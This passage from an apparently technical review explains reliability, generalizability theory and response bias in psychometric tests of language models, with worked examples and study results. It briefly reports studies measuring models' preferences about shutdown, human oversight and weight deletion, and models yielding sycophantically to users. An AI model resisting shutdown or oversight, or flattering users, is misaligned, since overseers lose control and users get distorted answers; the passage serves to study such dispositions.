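Other dispositions have no such check. In one extraversion item, an assistant has two days to book a trip. It can call a travel agent and finish in minutes, or spend several hours comparing websites. The annotated interval, [−2, +3], implies that calling is the correct choice, but comparing websites would also get the user there on time.

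The method has the advantage that its intervals don't depend on which models were tested. Estimating them from answers would need far more independent models than researchers usually have. An error that moved all the intervals by the same amount would also leave the ranking of models intact, although any claim that a model is "neutral" would be wrong. Errors that differ from item to item are more harmful, because two models with the same θ can then get different scores if they are tested on different items. Researchers could estimate the size of these errors by having several people and several language models annotate the same items, then recomputing each θ with each set of intervals.

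## Reliability and generalizability: how much of a score would recur

Annotators' errors are one of several reasons why a model might get a different score if a tester measured it again. Different items, prompt wordings or runs could also change it. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores between respondents that would recur in such a repetition. In the terms of the true-score equation, X = T + E, it is

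$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 0.09 and the errors have a variance of 0.03, the reliability is 0.75. Reliability depends on what counts as a repetition of the measurement, and the common coefficients differ mainly in this respect.

### Cronbach's alpha

*Cronbach's alpha* treats the items of a single test as repetitions of each other:

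$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. Suppose ten items each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0.3. The item variances add up to 10 and the total has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37, so alpha is 0.81. With twenty such items, alpha is 0.90 only because there are more items.

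Since the items share one prompt wording and one run, alpha cannot show how much either affects the score. It also counts as true score anything that makes the answers rise and fall together. In the response model of Meyer and colleagues, for instance, a bias towards high numbers raises the answers to all items keyed in the same direction, so it increases alpha among those items just as a trait would. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) raises the possibility that a model recognizes items on the same theme and answers them consistently without having the disposition.

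Alpha can even stay the same when the answers are clearly wrong. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared real people's answers to questions about computers and mobile devices with those of language models given personas. Among people who had not used the internet in the past month, 78% of the answers about computers were in the lowest category, versus 17% for personas with the same description. Alpha for the personas was still about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human values. This is because alpha depends only on the ratio of the item variances to the variance of the total, and both were about half their human size or less. In the ten-item example, halving both the 10 and the 37 leaves alpha at 0.81.

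### Test-retest stability and temperature zero

*Test-retest stability* is the agreement between scores when the same respondents take the same test twice. Testers usually report it as a correlation, or as an intraclass correlation, which also falls if all the scores shift. It doesn't measure how much scores depend on the choice of items or their wording, because these are the same both times.

Language models often score very high on this measure. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 fictional people three times, and the intraclass correlation averaged 0.965. The models still disagreed with each other about how attractive the same people were, with average ratings ranging from 3.87 to 5.09. Scores that are stable across runs may also change across languages. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*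 found that a model's profiles differed more between Chinese and English than between repeated runs in one language.

At temperature zero, test-retest stability is close to perfect by construction. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, notes that rounding and the way servers batch requests can still cause small differences. A coefficient of 0.99 at this temperature therefore mostly reflects the setting itself.

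Temperature zero can also exaggerate differences between models. Suppose one model rates a statement 3 with probability 51% and 4 with probability 49%, and another has the two probabilities reversed. Over many runs at temperature one, their average ratings would be 3.49 and 3.51. At temperature zero, the first always answers 3 and the second always answers 4, so a difference of 0.02 points becomes a full point. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate words that humans had also rated. For all ten models, the average of five runs at temperature one correlated more strongly with the human ratings than the single answer at temperature zero did, though the average gain was only 0.032.

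Scores sometimes look repeatable because a service is returning saved responses instead of querying the model again. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to score the same answers several times. At first, the service relaying the requests answered 99.8% of the repeats with a stored copy of an earlier response. The measured variance between runs was zero, and only the response identifiers showed that the responses were copies.

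Changing the prompt's wording is a more demanding test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats sensitivity to wording as a failure of *parallel-forms reliability*, the agreement between versions of a test that should be equivalent. It cites research in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. The effect depends on the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five wordings of each task and found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 9.3% for a questionnaire about values, but 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. These percentages are not reliabilities, because reliability also depends on how much models differ from one another. A variation of 2.5% would hardly matter if models typically differed by 20%, but it would obscure differences of 1%.

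### Generalizability theory

To compare these sources of error, a tester needs to estimate them together. Classical test theory has a single error term, E. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits that term into parts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists raters, items and occasions as typical sources of error.

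The theory calls whatever the tester wants to tell apart the *object of measurement*. Here it is the model. A *facet* is a source of measurement variation, such as items or prompt wordings, and the tester regards the ones in the test as a sample from a larger set that would have served equally well. In a *crossed* design, every model answers every item under every wording. The score of model m on item i under wording w is then

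$$X_{miw} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_w + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mw} + \nu_{iw} + \nu_{miw,e}$$

where μ is the overall average and each ν is a deviation from it. The model term νₘ is the model's general level, and its variance is the signal. An item that raises every model's score contributes to νᵢ. The model × item term, νₘᵢ, captures cases in which models respond differently to particular items. If model A scores 4 and 2 on two items and model B scores 3 on both, the models have the same average, and the only difference between them is in this term. The last term, the *residual*, combines whatever is specific to one model, item and wording with the noise of a single run.

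A *generalizability study*, or G study, estimates the variance of each term. A *decision study*, or D study, then uses these variances to predict the reliability of tests with other numbers of items and wordings. When all models answer the same items under the same wordings, the item and wording terms raise or lower every model equally and cancel out of the comparison. The *generalizability coefficient* therefore includes only the terms that involve the model:

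$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{n_w}+\dfrac{\sigma_{miw,e}^2}{n_i n_w}}$$

Here nᵢ is the number of items and n_w the number of wordings.

Suppose a G study of a caution test gives variances of 0.10 for model, 0.60 for model × item, 0.10 for model × wording and 0.80 for the residual. One answer per model would have a reliability of 0.10/1.60, or 0.06. With 20 items and 4 wordings, the error variance is 0.60/20 + 0.10/4 + 0.80/80 = 0.030 + 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.065, and the reliability rises to 0.10/0.165, or 0.61.

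With 4 wordings, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.80, however many items the test has. Adding items shrinks the first and last error terms towards zero, but the 0.025 from wordings remains, so the coefficient approaches 0.10/0.125 = 0.80. With one wording, the limit is 0.50, even though model × item variance is six times as large as model × wording variance.

| Items | Wordings | Answers per model | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
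|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The last column shows roughly how far apart two models' scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The formula, from Anand, is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. Scores in this example have a standard deviation of 0.32, so even a test with a reliability of 0.90 can barely distinguish two models that are one standard deviation apart.

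### Which errors count

The coefficient is appropriate for ranking models on one test. It overstates reliability when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold, or with a score from a different set of items, because the item and wording terms no longer cancel. The *index of dependability*, Φ, adds these terms to the error. If the variance in the example is 0.50 for items, 0.20 for wordings and 0.10 for their interaction, the error for 20 items and 4 wordings rises from 0.065 to 0.141, and Φ is 0.41.

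*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) found such a gap when seven language models scored companies' earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and climate risk. The average of the seven models reached a reliability of 0.80 for ranking the calls on ten measures, but for the level of the scores on only five. Differences between calls that the models agreed on accounted for 34.4% of the variation in scores. Differences in how high the models scored overall accounted for 33.4%, and their disagreements about particular calls, together with noise, for 32.2%.

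A tester must also decide whether the test items are all that matters or a sample from a wider set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a distinction that the US standards agency NIST makes between accuracy on a benchmark's own items and accuracy on the wider set they represent. If a company will only ever use the 20 requests in the caution test, each model's particular reactions to them are part of what it wants to know. The model × item contribution of 0.03 then counts as signal rather than error, and the coefficient rises from 0.61 to 0.13/0.165 = 0.79. This higher coefficient is based on the same answers but applies only to those 20 requests.

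With one run per combination of model, item and wording, a G study cannot show whether the residual of 0.80 is run-to-run noise or a stable reaction to that combination. Even with 14,400 automated essay scores, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) had to treat the four-way interaction as part of the residual, because it had only one score per combination of student, task and two parts of the scoring system. Anand concludes that the noise floor cannot be computed from a single-run design, and ran every combination three times. That is true of the noise between runs, but the coefficient of a single-run test requires only the sum of noise and interaction, which a single-run study can estimate.

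Repeated runs are therefore useful for measuring the noise, but they can be a poor way to reduce error. If the whole 0.80 were noise, running the test of 20 items and 4 wordings five times would raise its coefficient only from 0.61 to 0.64. Spreading the same 400 answers per model over 50 items and 8 wordings would raise it to 0.79. Anand likewise found that a single run was best at every budget examined.

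### A ceiling on what more items can buy

Most published decompositions of language models' scores analyze judges' ratings of answer quality, not dispositions. They are still relevant because many tests of dispositions also use a language model to judge whether an answer was safe or sycophantic.

Anand's study is the largest of these, with about 350,000 judgments. The object of measurement was the *system*, meaning a model with a particular prompt configuration, and there were 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three configurations each. Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5. The coefficient has the same form as before, with judges in place of wordings:

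$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\dfrac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_i n_j}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_r}}$$

Here s stands for systems, i for items, j for judges and r for runs. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term vanishes except σₛⱼ², the variance due to different judges favouring different systems. The ceiling on reliability is then σₛ²/(σₛ² + σₛⱼ²).

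| Source of the items | Ceiling with nine judges in the study | Ceiling with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Items screened for telling systems apart | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The ceilings are for a test with a single judge, and the last column assumes 30 items and three runs. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate served through another provider, so the figures for the six current judges are more useful for choosing a judge today. The algebra implies that there is a ceiling, but how high it is depends on which judges a tester would accept.

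The ceiling also depends on the question the judge answers. On matched MT-Bench material, the benchmark's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, it rose to 0.986. Comparing answers introduced another error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

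Reliability also depends on whether the respondent is a model or a system, meaning a model with a particular prompt configuration. On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the variance between systems came from different prompt configurations of the same model. Treating the model as the respondent lowered the nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404, so a benchmark may be adequate for comparing systems but poor for comparing models.

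### Judges who disagree, and judges who err together

Single-judge scores can be misleading even when the test has many items. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each and also judge all the answers. They split the variance of each model's scores into parts for the question (which they call the scenario), the generation of an answer, the judge and a residual. Three of the five models show the range:

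| Variance of a single score | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.530 | 0.634 | 0.393 |
| Generation | 0.266 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.339 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 0.564 | 0.830 |

Scenarios are often the largest source of variance in a single score, but averaging over 80 of them divides their contribution by 80. For GPT-5.2, the scenario, generation and residual terms together contribute 1.274/80 = 0.016 to the variance of the average. If a single judge scores everything, averaging does not reduce the judge term, which stays at 0.339, or 96% of the total. The generation variance falls to about zero for the more capable models, so generating their answers again would barely change their scores. Because run-to-run stability differs between models, a single figure for all of them could be wrong for each one.

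A judge that is equally strict with every model does not affect the ranking, so the 96% overstates the problem for comparisons. But judges also disagree about which model is better. Qwen ranked itself tied for first, while the five judges together ranked it last. With five scores per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of resampled trials. Rotating the judges so that each scored equally often reduced this to 20% with the same number of scores.

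Zhu (2026) warns in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that some coefficients seem to describe a judge but do not. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims, and 180 answers yielded usable verdicts. The correct verdicts were known because the answers had been built from those lists. KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. The close match was partly luck, since random errors at the judge's error rates would have given about 0.47.

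The reliability coefficient KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers vary in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% could get nearly the same KR-20, 0.451 and 0.457, if the second judged a more varied set.

The paper's other two warnings concern pass-or-fail decisions. A version of the index of dependability used with a pass mark lies between 0 and 1, so a reader might mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. It was between 0.54 and 0.68 even when every verdict was correct. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a decision would match the one based on a wider set of claims, was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the same verdicts. A tester can detect both problems by computing each coefficient on verdicts known to be correct. To find out how much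 the judge contributes, a tester needs such verdicts or a design that varies the judge or its instructions.

Psychometricians call this dependence on variety "range restriction," and it affects tests of models too. In the caution example, replacing the models with close relatives whose variance is 0.02 would lower the coefficient from 0.61 to 0.24 without changing the error or the smallest detectable difference. Żatuchin gives an extreme case from a study of how many brands models name when asked for recommendations. With five runs per question, the coefficient was 0.96 across 250 different questions and 0.27 across five versions of one question.

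Adding judges reduces only the errors they do not share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate school lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining models made the ratings match the pupils' learning less closely. A panel of such judges could give a highly repeatable score for caution or sycophancy that repeated the same error each time.

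### Decompositions of dispositions

Few studies have applied the theory to what models tend to do or prefer. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work. It used five instruments that asked about preferences in different ways. For example, one made the model choose between two outcomes, and another raised the intensity of an unwelcome outcome until the model gave up points to avoid it. Hung ran each combination of model, outcome and instrument five times. The analysis included only the five models with complete data, which were from the generation of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

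The object of measurement was a model's *profile*, or how it ranks the outcomes relative to other models. The model × outcome variance, which every instrument shares, was 0.0279. The part of the profile that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963, and the variance between runs was 0.3279. For five instruments and five runs the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+0.1963/5+0.3279/25}=0.35$$

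The reliability of a score from one instrument and one run is 0.05. Doubling the runs from five to ten would raise reliability only from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

This projection assumes that the instruments are interchangeable samples from one population, which seems doubtful. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost identical profiles (r = 0.99), and the two instruments that raised the intensity agreed well with each other (r = 0.86). Between these two pairs, Hung reports correlations of 0.01 and −0.29. The instruments may measure different things. If so, averaging 38 of them would give a stable number without a clear meaning. Hung acknowledges that a reversed scale in one instrument could also explain the negative correlation, but after removing any single instrument,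 at least 81% of the model-specific variance still depended on how the question was asked.

The coefficients behind this average varied widely between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight alone, but zero for deletion of the model's weights and for leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means only that these instruments could not distinguish the five models on that outcome.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. The models answered both directly and within *scaffolds*, programs that organize a model's work on a task. The reliability of a composite safety score was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.88. With only six models, the composite could be anywhere from useless to very good. Even a low value would not show that each disposition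 is measured unreliably, because the dispositions combined in the score may have little in common.

In the sycophancy results, the effect of a scaffold differed widely between models, even though the average barely changed. A scaffold that split each question into parts changed the average score of the six models by 0.2 percentage points. Under that scaffold, Opus 4.6 gave in to users 16.8 points more often, while Llama 4 did so 18.8 points less often. A test that always used one scaffold would count these effects as part of the models' dispositions.

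### When the interaction is the signal

Kriegmair and Wulff argue that the interaction between model and item is what makes a model an individual. Their ten open models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or feminine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They split the variance into four parts, whose names differ from the usual ones:

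| Source | Kriegmair and Wulff's term | Role in a standard trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Trait (consensus between models) | Cancels when models are compared |
| Model | Bias | Signal |
| Model × word | Idiosyncrasy | Error |
| Repeated run | Residual | Error |

On average, the consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how feminine or masculine it is. In simulated data with no interaction, idiosyncrasy never exceeded 0.033%.

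The simulation leaves little doubt that models differ in how they rate particular words. But with so many ratings, even a tiny interaction would be significant, so the 16.9% is more informative than the significance. A more serious limitation is that each scale used a fixed prompt. The idiosyncrasy therefore includes reactions that depend on the combination of model, word and wording, and some of it might disappear under another wording. In Hung's data, most of the model-specific profile disappeared when the instrument changed.

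Kriegmair and Wulff partly answer this objection. They predicted a model's deviations on one scale from deviations on the other 13, which had different prompts. A model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations did. So some of the pattern carries over across prompts, but we can't tell how much from the ratio, since a ratio of 2 could mean 4% against 2%.

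Whether the interaction is signal or error depends on the claim. The claim that one model is more cautious than another is about a difference in general level that should hold for new requests, so reactions to the particular requests in the test count as error, as standard practice assumes. Kriegmair and Wulff call the general level "bias", which is too strong a term here. High ratings on every item may reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, but a model that refuses more requests of every kind may simply be more cautious.

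Standard practice fails when caution is read as a disposition to respond to risk. In the earlier example, models A and B refused equally often on average, but only A's refusal rate rose with the risk, from 5% to 95%. The variance between the models is therefore zero, and so is the generalizability coefficient. Their difference in response to risk appears only in the model × item interaction.

But not all of that interaction would be a disposition. A model may refuse one request about fireworks because of an odd phrase in it, and this reaction will recur whenever the tester repeats the request. For a claim about caution, the reaction is still error, because it doesn't predict how the model will respond to other requests of equal risk. Only the part of the interaction that features of the situation predict counts as a disposition. To separate the two, a tester could write two differently worded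 sets of requests at the same four risk levels and calculate how much each model's refusals rise from the lowest level to the highest. Suppose the first set gives the rises in the example, 90 points for A and zero for B. If the second set gives 86 and 4, the difference in responsiveness has recurred with new items. If it gives 40 and 45, the first set mostly measured reactions to its particular requests.

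## Response bias: when answers follow the scale and not the question

A score can stay stable across new runs, wordings and items without measuring the trait it is named after. One cause is *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Psychologists have worried about it since the 1950s. They usually guard against it with *balanced keying*, using about as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones.

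### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues write the rating that respondent i gives to item j as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, bᵢ is the respondent's bias, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The trait θᵢ is in rating points, so a θ of 3 is neutral.

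Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let F be the respondent's mean rating of the forward-keyed items and R the mean rating of the reverse-keyed ones, before anyone flips them. Then

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait pushes the two means apart, while the bias moves both in the same direction. Half their difference therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

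$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

Suppose a model has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 on a neuroticism scale. It agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool. Its estimated trait is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, which is nearly neutral, and its estimated bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. A tester who used only the forward items would report a neuroticism of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse items would flip the 3.8 and report 2.2.

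More generally, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. In the table, model A is the one just described, and model B has a trait of 3.4 and a bias of −0.6.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Score of model B | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

B is slightly more neurotic, but a tester could make either model look much more neurotic than the other by choosing the items.

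The two means also show whether trait or bias is responsible for the differences within a group of respondents. Noise on one item is independent of noise on another, so it drops out of the covariance between F and R, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; 2m - \theta + b) = -\sigma_\theta^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta,b) - \mathrm{Cov}(b,\theta) + \sigma_b^2 = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the covariance is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are uncorrelated, F and R both have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b² apart from noise, so their correlation ρ is the difference of the two variances divided by their sum. The share of the variance due to bias is then

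$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation is −0.82 in people, which gives a bias share of 9%, and +0.68 in language models, which gives a bias share of 84%.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item personality inventory to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models, including three Claude models and three from the GPT-5.4 family. Each model counted as one respondent and was given each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. They compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people to the same inventory. On each of its five scales, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed.

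| Correlation between forward and reverse means | All 56 models | Without five constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The five constant responders were small or mid-sized open models that gave the same number to every item. Excluding them weakens the correlations but does not change any of their signs. Across all 56 models, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variance that trait and bias produce together, compared with 9–16% in people. The noise left after averaging over items pulls both figures towards 50%, so the true gap should be slightly wider.

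The 81–90% is the share of bias in the models' forward and reverse means, not in their finished trait scores. Flipping the reverse items removes most of the bias when the keying is nearly balanced. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so the bias enters the score with a weight of 0.1 and its variance with a weight of 0.01. With 84% bias before flipping, only about 5% of the systematic variance in the finished score is bias. On a scale with only forward items, it would be 84%. The finding is therefore most damaging for tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, which include many of the tests that researchers have given to language models.

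A large bias share also doesn't prove that the models lack the trait, because the share describes only the differences between models. If all 56 models were equally and extremely agreeable, bias would account for 100% of their differences. But in this sample the estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale, so a strong shared profile doesn't explain the large bias share.

### Why one-sided tests look reliable

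To test how much a shared bias can raise Cronbach's alpha, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments from a study of risk preference in 1,507 people to the five personality scales, for a total of 29. Some instruments had no reverse-keyed items, while in others half the items were reverse-keyed.

Among the models, the larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between its items (r = −0.95). On instruments with almost only forward items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha became negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. The relation was much weaker in the human data (r = −0.41), and people's answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments.

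The high values are clearly misleading, but the low ones are harder to interpret than Meyer and colleagues suggest. Suppose each item's variance consists of 0.1 from the trait, 0.5 from bias and 0.4 from noise, and compare two tests of ten items:

| | Alpha | Share of score variance due to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten forward items | 0.94 | 16% |
| Five forward, five reverse | 0.32 | 71% |

The balanced test has the lower alpha, although it is by far the better measure of the trait. The bias cancels in the total, but it still makes forward and reverse items disagree, which lowers alpha. So a low alpha on a short balanced test doesn't show that the trait is absent. The problem shrinks in longer tests: with 60 balanced items, alpha in this example would be 0.86 and the trait's share would be 94%. Alpha can also be negative for other reasons. Contreras calculated it within single models,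 treating each model's 30 runs as the respondents, and found values near or below zero where a model's answers barely varied from run to run.

Behavioural tasks fail in the same way. In a lottery task, each problem offers a safe and a risky option, labelled A and B. If the risky option is always B, a model that prefers the label B looks extremely risk-seeking. If the risky option is B in only half the problems, the same model takes the risk half the time and its choices show no consistent attitude to risk. The relation between keying and consistency held for tasks as well as for self-reports, so replacing questionnaires with choices doesn't solve the problem unless the tester also varies which label marks the risky option.

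Earlier work found that language models prefer certain labels. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from a US census survey to a range of models, and all of them favoured the option labelled A. When the answers were averaged over every possible order of the options, those of base models (models without training as assistants) were close to uniform, which left little that could count as an opinion.

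One task, "decisions from description", has a flaw that could exaggerate the bias. Respondents read the odds of each gamble, and the position of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A respondent who avoids risks with gains and takes them with losses, as people typically do, could therefore pick the same label every time and appear to prefer that label. The flaw affects only one of the 29 instruments, so it can't account for the overall pattern.

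Meyer and colleagues also varied how they asked the questions. They showed each item alone or after the preceding items, and kept or reversed the order of the options. They either had the model write its answer or used the scores it assigned to the possible answers. These choices gave eight conditions, and in two more the models saw real people's recorded answers. The correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, both for models above 7.5 billion parameters and for those below.

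### Whether the bias is acquiescence

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It's the best-known response bias in people. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimated effect of about 10% in humans. If language models had learned it from human text, most should have a positive b.

The first evidence supported this. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave a 50-item inventory to three models and compared their answers with those of about a million people. Its "agree bias" is the mean score on forward items minus the mean flipped score on reverse items. On a five-point scale this is F − (6 − R), or twice Meyer's b. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 (b = 0.3) and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (b = 0.75). The human average was near zero. GPT-4's value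 was within the normal human range, though higher than 89% of people's.

Three models are too few to establish a direction. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports an acquiescence effect of +1.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and −11.9 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The order of the answer options had a larger effect on both models (24.9 and 45.8, respectively). In the sample of 56 models, the bias was again positive for some and negative for others. Meyer and colleagues conclude that neither acquiescence nor sycophancy explains it, since both should push models in one direction. They found that a model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less stable across questionnaires and tasks. They do not explain where the bias comes from.

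Braun tested five models, up to GPT-4o, on about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was valid or void. The other versions asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

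The published counts don't support this reading. GPT-4o chose the first option ("valid" in the example) for 2,129 of 3,394 neutral English questions. If wording made no difference, it should have accepted the corresponding statement equally often under every wording. Instead, it accepted the statement 1,249 times when asked directly, 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed, and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed, where "no" means acceptance. The other four models also accepted the statement less often under all three wordings than they chose the first option in the neutral questions. Braun reports the 1,476 as an increase in "no" by comparing it with the 1,265 neutral choices of the second option, but a "no" to this question corresponds to the first. The counts look like a tendency to reject statements, the opposite of acquiescence, though a preference for whichever option the neutral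 question named first could also have produced them. The result is limited to English, since the German and Polish questions showed no consistent pattern.

Newer models show little acquiescence on average when they answer as someone else. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 models, up to the generation of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 100 real employees and a 68-item survey about work. They measured acquiescence as the average of the forward and reverse means. The median model was only 0.21 human standard deviations above the human average. Its forward means were lower than people's and its reverse means higher, so it distinguished less sharply between opposite statements. This is compatible with the two-sided bias in Meyer's sample, because the median can be near zero even when models have large biases in both directions.

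An earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, put GPT-5.4 mini's acquiescence at +1.29 standard deviations, but the corrected figure is +0.21. The audit had subtracted the mean of the reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed items, which measures the trait instead of acquiescence (in Meyer's terms, it is twice the trait's distance from the midpoint). On that index, someone who follows the content and averages 4.5 on forward items and 1.5 on reverse items scores 3.0, while someone who answers 5 to everything scores zero. The audit had also flipped the human answers to reverse-keyed items but not the models'.

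The half-sum can also be misleading when a model mishandles negative wording. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the scale instead of text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, had an average rating of 3.86 for "I usually resist new ideas", compared with 1.86 among people. Its mean on reverse items was 6.2 human standard deviations above the human value, while its mean on forward items was 0.85 below. The model had no general tendency to agree, but it seems to have answered many negatively worded statements as if they were positive, and its half-sum indicated strong acquiescence.

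The example of 4.2 and 3.8 is open to the same doubt. The model may have a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. Or it may have a trait of 4.2 and no bias, but misread the reverse-keyed items, on which it should have averaged 1.8. In the second case, the all-forward test was right. The two means can't distinguish these cases, but Meyer and colleagues have some evidence against misreading. When they kept only reverse-keyed items without a negation, such as "I keep my cool", the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by −0.03 to +0.08. The Barratt scale, a test of impulsivity, has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items and showed the same loss of consistency. So if models are misreading reverse-keyed items, explicit negation isn't the cause.

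### Social desirability, which balanced keying cannot remove

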